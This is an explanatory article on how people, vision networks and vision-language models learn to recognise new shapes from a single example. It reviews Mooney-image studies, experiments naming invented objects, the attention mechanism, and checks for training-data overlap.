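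A delay could mean that signals travel backwards, but weak evidence could also take longer to build up on a one-way path. Other results make feedback more likely. Teufel and colleagues found that knowledge of a whole object affects the detection of tiny edges, and the small part of the picture that a single neuron responds to doesn't contain that knowledge. Flounders and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 18 people. The physical features of the picture dominated the recordings for the first 300 milliseconds, and activity related to recognition dominated from about 500 milliseconds.

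### A network that stores what it has seen

Ordinary networks don't seem to benefit from having seen the original. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* tested three CNNs pretrained on ImageNet. They recognised Mooney versions of photographs from their training set no better than Mooney versions of new photographs. The best of them did about as well as four- and five-year-olds who hadn't seen the originals. But processing a photograph among 1.3 million others during training is hardly comparable to having just seen it. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test the effect of showing the networks the original immediately beforehand.

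Hachisuka and colleagues built a vision transformer with a separate store for such information. One module accumulates information from the pictures the network has processed, and another uses it to recognise the next picture. When the network first receives a Mooney image, the store contains nothing specific to that picture. The network then processes the original, and the first module stores information from it. When the network receives the Mooney image again, the second module combines the stored information with the black and white patches.

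Seeing the original changes the store's contents but not the network's weights. In-context learning also uses an example without retraining. Liu told WSN that leaving the weights unchanged is a limitation of the model, because in people such learning changes the connections between brain cells. A temporary store also doesn't explain how the effect lasts for months.

According to NYU Langone, the network learned from one exposure much as people do, and did better than leading models that lacked a comparable module. This is evidence that such a module can produce the effect. It is weaker evidence that the module caused the better performance, because separate models usually also differ in training and design. The cleanest test is to compare two copies of the same network, trained in the same way, one with the module and one without.

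The network also needed training on many pictures, including Mooney images, before it could do this. The original gave it one example of how to interpret one picture, but it had already learned how to use such examples, as networks do in meta-learning. Eric Oermann, one of the senior researchers, said that no AI tool had yet been capable of one-shot learning like people's. This is wrong as a general claim, because in 2021 Polis and Ilin's network matched people at recognising new characters from one example. The claim is more plausible for Mooney images.

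People develop this ability during childhood. The experiment with the three CNNs also tested 13 adults and 72 children aged 4 to 12. Participants watched a photograph fade into its Mooney version, in which they had to touch particular features, such as a cowboy's hat. After seeing the photograph, adults found features in Mooney images they hadn't recognised at first as accurately as in those they had recognised unaided. The youngest children benefited much less from the photograph, and many touched a hat-shaped patch in the wrong place. Among the children, only the 10- to 12-year-olds did about as well as adults. The younger children could name the objects in the photographs, so unfamiliarity with the objects doesn't explain the difference. They may have had less flexible representations of the objects or weaker feedback between brain areas, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

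Experience with pictures may also matter. The same researchers cite a study in which adults from an isolated tribe, who had seen few pictures of any kind, benefited less from seeing the originals than Western adults did.

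## Showing a new object once to a vision-language model

The network that learned to interpret Mooney images needed a special module to use an original picture without changing its weights. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can do something similar without such a module. A user can show the model a strange object with the caption "dax", then show it another picture and ask what it is. If the model answers "a dax", it has learned the name in context from one example.

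### How a caption can name a later picture

The model turns each patch of a picture, and each short piece of text (a token), into a list of numbers. Attention then lets every position in the input draw on earlier ones. From the list at position i the model computes a query q_i, and from the list at each earlier position j it computes a key k_j and a value v_j. The share of attention that position i gives to position j is

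a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all the positions it can draw on. Position i then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share.

Suppose the input contains captioned pictures of a dax and a lamp, then a second picture of a dax with an unfinished caption. The numbers the model computes at the end of that caption reflect the second dax picture, and its numbers for the words "dax" and "lamp" reflect the pictures beside them. If the match q · k/√d is 4 for "dax" and 1 for "lamp", and these are the only words compared, "dax" gets e⁴/(e⁴ + e) ≈ 95% of the attention, and the model will probably continue with that word. Real models have dozens of layers, each doing many such calculations in parallel, but the principle is similar to how a matching network compares a new character with its examples.

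The weights that produce the queries, keys and values stay fixed, and only the shares of attention depend on the input. The model can therefore use a new category without retraining on many examples of it, which critics had long said networks must do. As in meta-learning, though, the ability to use an example comes from a great deal of earlier training. The learning is temporary, because the model can no longer name a dax once the example is no longer in its input.

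### Ninety objects with invented names

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested how well vision-language models learn an object's name from one picture. Their Novel Visual References Dataset starts from 90 objects. Thirty are familiar, such as chairs and tree frogs. Another thirty combine familiar things, such as a lion covered in feathers or a cross between a boar and a toaster. The last thirty are meant to resemble nothing in the real world. The researchers made these by giving an image generator random combinations of outline, material, structure, surface and colour. One might be a squat pyramid with inward-curving faces and six curly protrusions.

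Every object got an invented name, even the familiar ones, so a chair was called a "blomwich". The researchers then distorted each object in eleven ways. Five were simple operations such as adding noise or shifting the colours. For the other six, they changed the texture, the background or the artistic style, deformed the shape, added parts or removed parts. They applied each distortion up to 20 times, each time to the previous result. Some sequences ended early, for example because an object had no parts left to remove. The collection has 19,176 images.

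The tests covered three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights each (Qwen2-VL, Idefics3 and Molmo2) and two commercial ones, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the naming test, a model received the original object labelled with its invented name, along with four similar-looking pictures with ordinary one-word captions. It then had to complete the caption of a distorted version of the object.

One captioned picture was often enough for a model to use the new name. All five models used new names most often for the fully novel objects and least often for the familiar ones, with the combinations in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the invented names most, while GPT-4o mini was especially likely to use ordinary names. Models that adopted a name generally kept using it as the distortion grew, though less often.

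Tür and colleagues compare the trouble with familiar objects to children's reluctance to accept a second name for something they can already name. But the test asked for the word that best described the picture, and "chair" is a perfectly good description of a chair. A model that ignores "blomwich" may have learned the word and still prefer the usual one. For the three open models, the researchers also measured how probable the model considered the invented name, whether or not it would have chosen it:

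(1/N) · Σ_i log P(t_i | everything before it)

where t_1 to t_N are the tokens that make up the name. The results were similar. The invented names of familiar objects had low probabilities at every level of distortion, and overall the probabilities fell as the distortion grew.

A model could also succeed with novel objects without comparing shapes closely. The four other pictures had ordinary names, so the model could give the only invented word to any unfamiliar object. Ruling this out would require showing several novel objects with different invented names and checking whether the model can tell them apart.

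### How far the new name stretches

For a direct comparison with people, the researchers showed thirty adults pairs of an original and a distorted version. The adults rated whether both could have the invented name, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each adult rated 80 pairs, and three adults rated each of the 800 pairs, for a total of 2,400 ratings.

People's and models' ratings both fell most when the object lost or gained parts. They also fell when its shape was deformed, but changes of colour and background made much less difference. Adults extend a name to new objects mainly by shape, and these models seem to do so too. Across 56 combinations of distortion and strength, the rank correlation between people's average ratings and a model's ranged from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini.

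A rank correlation compares only the order of the ratings, so it would be perfect even if a model rated every picture two points higher than people did. The models did give much higher ratings. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, so they tended to reject the name, while most models were still between 4 (neutral) and 6 (agree). The models' ratings also became very low, but only after still more parts were removed.

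By the last step, people also rated the fully novel objects about two points lower than the familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings hardly depended on the kind of object. Tür and colleagues relate this to the theory that people believe familiar categories have a hidden essence, which survives changes in appearance. A simpler explanation is that people know how much chairs vary but have seen only one example of the novel object. Because the models draw wider boundaries, a person and a model shown the same dax will often disagree about whether another object is a dax, though, as with the invented outlines, the models' boundaries aren't strictly wrong.

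Some of the high ratings may come from a tendency to agree. When the researchers paired entirely different objects, Qwen2-VL most often answered 3, but it answered 6 in 30% of cases. Most of these sixes came when the second object was fully novel, as one would expect from a model that gives novel objects strange names. The human participants' trials included five pairs of unrelated pictures as an attention check, and everyone passed. The researchers tested no other model with mismatched objects, so it is unclear how far the same tendency explains the other models' ratings.

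The pictures add some uncertainty. The researchers checked 100 pairs of successive images with the more complex distortions and found 18 faulty, for instance because the generator had removed one part and added another elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped make and check the pictures, which could have given it an advantage.

### Five hieroglyphs called Class 1 to Class 5

A harder test uses similar categories with meaningless labels. Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* with three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights and twelve sets of pictures, including Egyptian hieroglyphs, Lego bricks and yoga poses. The model saw one picture from each of five categories, labelled "Class 1" to "Class 5", and had to classify a sixth picture. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On average across the twelve sets, InternVL3 was right 23% of the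 time, Qwen3-VL 28% and Qwen2.5-VL 51%.

The researchers then split the task into five questions, one for each example. They asked the model whether that example and the new picture belonged to the same class, and measured how strongly it favoured "Yes". They chose the example with the strongest "Yes". The weights and the pictures were the same as before, but accuracy rose to about 80%. Two of the models improved even more on hieroglyphs, which are a good case of unfamiliar shapes.

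| Model | All five examples at once | One comparison at a time |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 21.0% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.1% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.0% | 94.5% |

The models could evidently tell the hieroglyphs apart. They failed in the first version because they had trouble linking each picture to an arbitrary label and retrieving the right link. With the signs' real names as labels, Qwen3-VL scored 82.4% even when it received all the examples at once. The anonymous version is closer to the human task, since a person learning "dax" has no real name to rely on.

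### Whether models look at the examples

The pictures may also matter less than the words around them. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B tasks where it had to work out a rule from example pictures and their answers. In one, the rule combined a red number and a blue number. When the researchers described the pictures in words, or had the model describe them first, it was right almost every time. Its accuracy was 78.3% when it was given the pictures with an instruction that hinted at the rule, and 44.8% when the instruction only told it to look at the examples and answer.

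Much of the model's apparent learning from pictures therefore came from the instruction. Shabtay and colleagues suspect that training is the reason. Ordinary text often gives a few examples before a similar case, but such sequences are probably rare with pictures. They trained the model further on 23,578 small problems, many of them about polygons and abstract shapes, in which no text stated the rule. Its accuracy on five tasks from another collection rose from 59.0% to 76.2%, about the same as the 76.1% scored by Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model in general. The model improved less when the training problems did state the rule.

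The researchers also measured how much the model relied on the examples by shuffling their answers or leaving the examples out.

| Accuracy with two examples | Before the training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples | 57.5% | 74.5% |
| Answers shuffled among the examples | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| No examples | 32.2% | 25.8% |

Even before the extra training, the model lost 19 points when the answers no longer matched the pictures, so it was using the examples, though much less than it could have. These tasks test whether a model can find a rule, which is harder than recognising a dax, so the weakness may matter less when the model only has to learn a name.

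### When earlier knowledge overrides the picture

Knowledge from training can also compete with the picture the model has to judge. Shown a peacock with three legs, a vision-language model will often answer that it has two. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, asked whether examples can correct such errors. They describe the model's answer A as a mixture of strategies s:

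p(A | picture, examples) = Σ_s p(A | picture, s) · p(s | picture, examples)

When a vision-language model is asked how many legs a peacock has in a picture that shows it with three, it can either recognise the peacock and recall that birds have two legs, or count. If it has a 70% chance of relying on recall, it will usually say "two". If examples of other animals with the wrong number of legs reduce that chance to 30%, it will usually say "three", although its ability to count hasn't changed.

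If this account is right, examples should help mainly when the picture conflicts with what the model has already learned. The researchers tested this on normal pictures and on pictures with altered legs, colours, directions, spatial relations or traffic-sign shapes, such as a diamond stop sign instead of an octagonal one. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion weights, by 27.2 percentage points on the altered pictures but only 2.9 points on the normal ones. For sign shapes, the gains were 15.6 and 0.2 points. If the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of picture.

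The model's attention changed in the same direction. With examples, two sizes of Qwen3-VL attended less to patches that they represented as, for example, "peacock" and more to patches that they represented as "leg". Blocking the first kind of patch made a model with 32 billion weights more accurate without any examples, by 6.2 points for the shapes of signs. This is better evidence than the change in attention, because it shows that those patches contributed to the errors.

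But the examples couldn't supply an ability that the model lacked. They didn't reliably help when the pictures showed 8 to 16 simple shapes, which are hard for these models to count. Smaller models, with 4 or 8 billion weights, also gained less from examples. Shuffling the answers hardly affected them, so they were probably learning little from the examples beyond the format. The models that Tür and colleagues ran on their own computers were about this size, so larger ones might more readily use "blomwich" as the name for a chair.

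These experiments used sixteen examples, which taught the model to rely on the picture rather than to recognise a new shape. They still suggest that a single captioned picture can direct a model to distinctions its representation already contains, much as a linear readout does, but probably can't add new ones.

### Newer models

The five models in the June experiment were well behind the best models of late 2026. There seems to be no published test of how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra learn new shapes from a few examples. The closest test of recent models is in *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026), which used Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra. The title refers to the philosopher Quine's puzzle about how someone who hears "gavagai" while a rabbit runs past can know what the word means.

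The researchers gave a model one picture of the target and a few pictures of non-targets, then had it classify new pictures as members or non-members of the target's category. The objects were artificial animals that combined a shape, a texture and a pattern. If a non-target shared the target's texture and pattern, for instance, only the shape could define the category. The researchers averaged the accuracy on members and non-members, so guessing would score 50%.

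| What defined the category | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Terra | Simple comparison of pictures (three pretrained vision networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 96.2% | 93.8% | 70% to 75% |
| Texture | 92.9% | 90.7% | 53% to 60% |
| Pattern | 82.0% | 81.2% | 54% to 55% |

Both models did best on shape, but the instructions had told them that only one of three features mattered: shape, texture or pattern. Without this hint, one model's overall score fell from 90.4% to 74.8% and the other's from 88.6% to 71.4%. Ogata and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble working out which features to consider.

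Part of the drop may be reasonable, however. Any of seven combinations of the three features could define the category. A non-target with the same texture and pattern rules out three of them (texture, pattern, and the two together) and leaves four: shape alone, or shape with either or both of the others. A new animal with the right shape but a different texture and pattern belongs to the category only if shape alone defines it. A model that rejects this animal is wrong only if it should have known that a single feature was enough. Ogata and colleagues report no human results, so it is unclear whether people would do better without the hint. The shapes also came from ordinary animals, such as cats, so only the combinations of features were new.

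Other 2026 tests of how strong models learn from pictures had mixed results. *KamonBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 five labelled Japanese family crests and asked them to describe 20 others in Japanese. Claude got none completely right and GPT got one, although both sometimes identified individual parts of a crest. In *MMCL-Bench* (2026), models had to learn rules and procedures from pictures, and the best, a version of GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, solved 26.5% of 102 tasks. Both tests require a long answer with no errors, which is much more than naming an object correctly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that adding material from demonstrations to the model's input raised its success rate on four robot tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, without changing its weights. So the newest models can learn a good deal from context, but these tests don't show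 how they would extend the name of an unfamiliar object to other objects.

### One example of a visual task

Models that generate video can learn in context too. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, which accept pictures and videos as examples and answer with a new video. In one task, the model had to change the amounts of red, green and blue (r, g, b, from 0 to 255) at every point of a picture:

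r′ = 255 − b,  g′ = g,  b′ = (r + 128) mod 256

A point with the values (200, 50, 30) becomes (225, 50, 72). The instructions always described the rule in words, but without an example, Omni's output was usually no closer to the right picture than the unchanged original was. The researchers tried 32 ways of arranging the examples for still pictures, and a single example reduced the error in 31 of them. Four examples usually reduced it further.

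An example with only the finished picture, and not the original, helped almost as much as a complete pair. Nobody can work out the rule from a finished picture alone, so the first example must mostly have shown the model what kind of result to produce. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this task recognition and distinguish it from task learning, in which a model infers the rule and keeps improving with more examples. The same distinction applies to new objects. A captioned picture of a dax shows both that the user wants invented names and what a dax looks like, but a model can benefit from knowing to use invented names without learning much about the dax's appearance.

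In the task closest to recognising a shape, the models had to follow an object through a video after seeing its outline in the first frame. One outline substantially reduced both models' errors. But the object and scene stayed the same, so this task measures tracking more than learning a category. Specialised systems still do better on such tasks.

### How to tell that a shape is new to a model

All these results depend on the model not having seen the objects before. Nobody outside the companies can search the commercial models' training data to check this. *KamonBench* contrasts this with testing people, who can be asked whether they have studied Japanese crests.

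One solution is to make the objects from scratch, as Tür and colleagues did. No pictures of their thirty novel objects existed before, but the generator that drew them was trained on existing pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that its tendencies probably show in the results. Another solution is to use recently discovered things. Ogata and colleagues collected 297 species that biologists had described since 2025. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% and GPT-6.1 Terra 75.7% when the non-targets came from the same genus as the target, and both scored over 92% when the non-targets were only distantly related. But a species new to science usually looks like its relatives, and photographs of it may already have been online under another name. Models released in 2026 could also have trained on pages from 2025.

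A third approach is to test the model without any examples. In *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, Qwen3-VL chose the right name for 95.1% of pictures from six standard collections without examples, and giving it one example of each category lowered this to 84.9%. On the six less common collections, it scored 57.0% without examples and 76.9% with them. High accuracy without examples strongly suggests that a test measures what the model already knew. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the shapes are new to the model, because it may have seen thousands of hieroglyphs without learning their names. The check doesn't work with invented names, since no model could know in advance that a chair will be called a "blomwich".

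Researchers who know the training pictures can measure how far the test pictures are from them. Shabtay and colleagues did this for their 23,578 problems, using distances in the representation of a separate vision network. They put each distance D on a scale between two reference points:

(D − D_same) / (D_photo − D_same)

Here D_same is the distance between two samples from the same training source, and D_photo is the distance from that source to ordinary photographs. A value near 0% means that the test looks just like the training pictures. Most of their tests scored between 70% and 170%, but one group scored 8%, and 93% of its pictures had a near-copy in the training set, so they removed it. The check covered only the problems they had added, not the far larger set of pictures on which Qwen3-VL was originally trained.

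The most convincing test would use a model whose training pictures are all publicly recorded. Researchers could find the closest match to each new object in those pictures and see whether the model learns less from one example when the match is worse. They would still have to decide whether to match whole objects or parts, because even the strangest objects in the June experiment are made of domes, rings and spikes, which are common in ordinary pictures.
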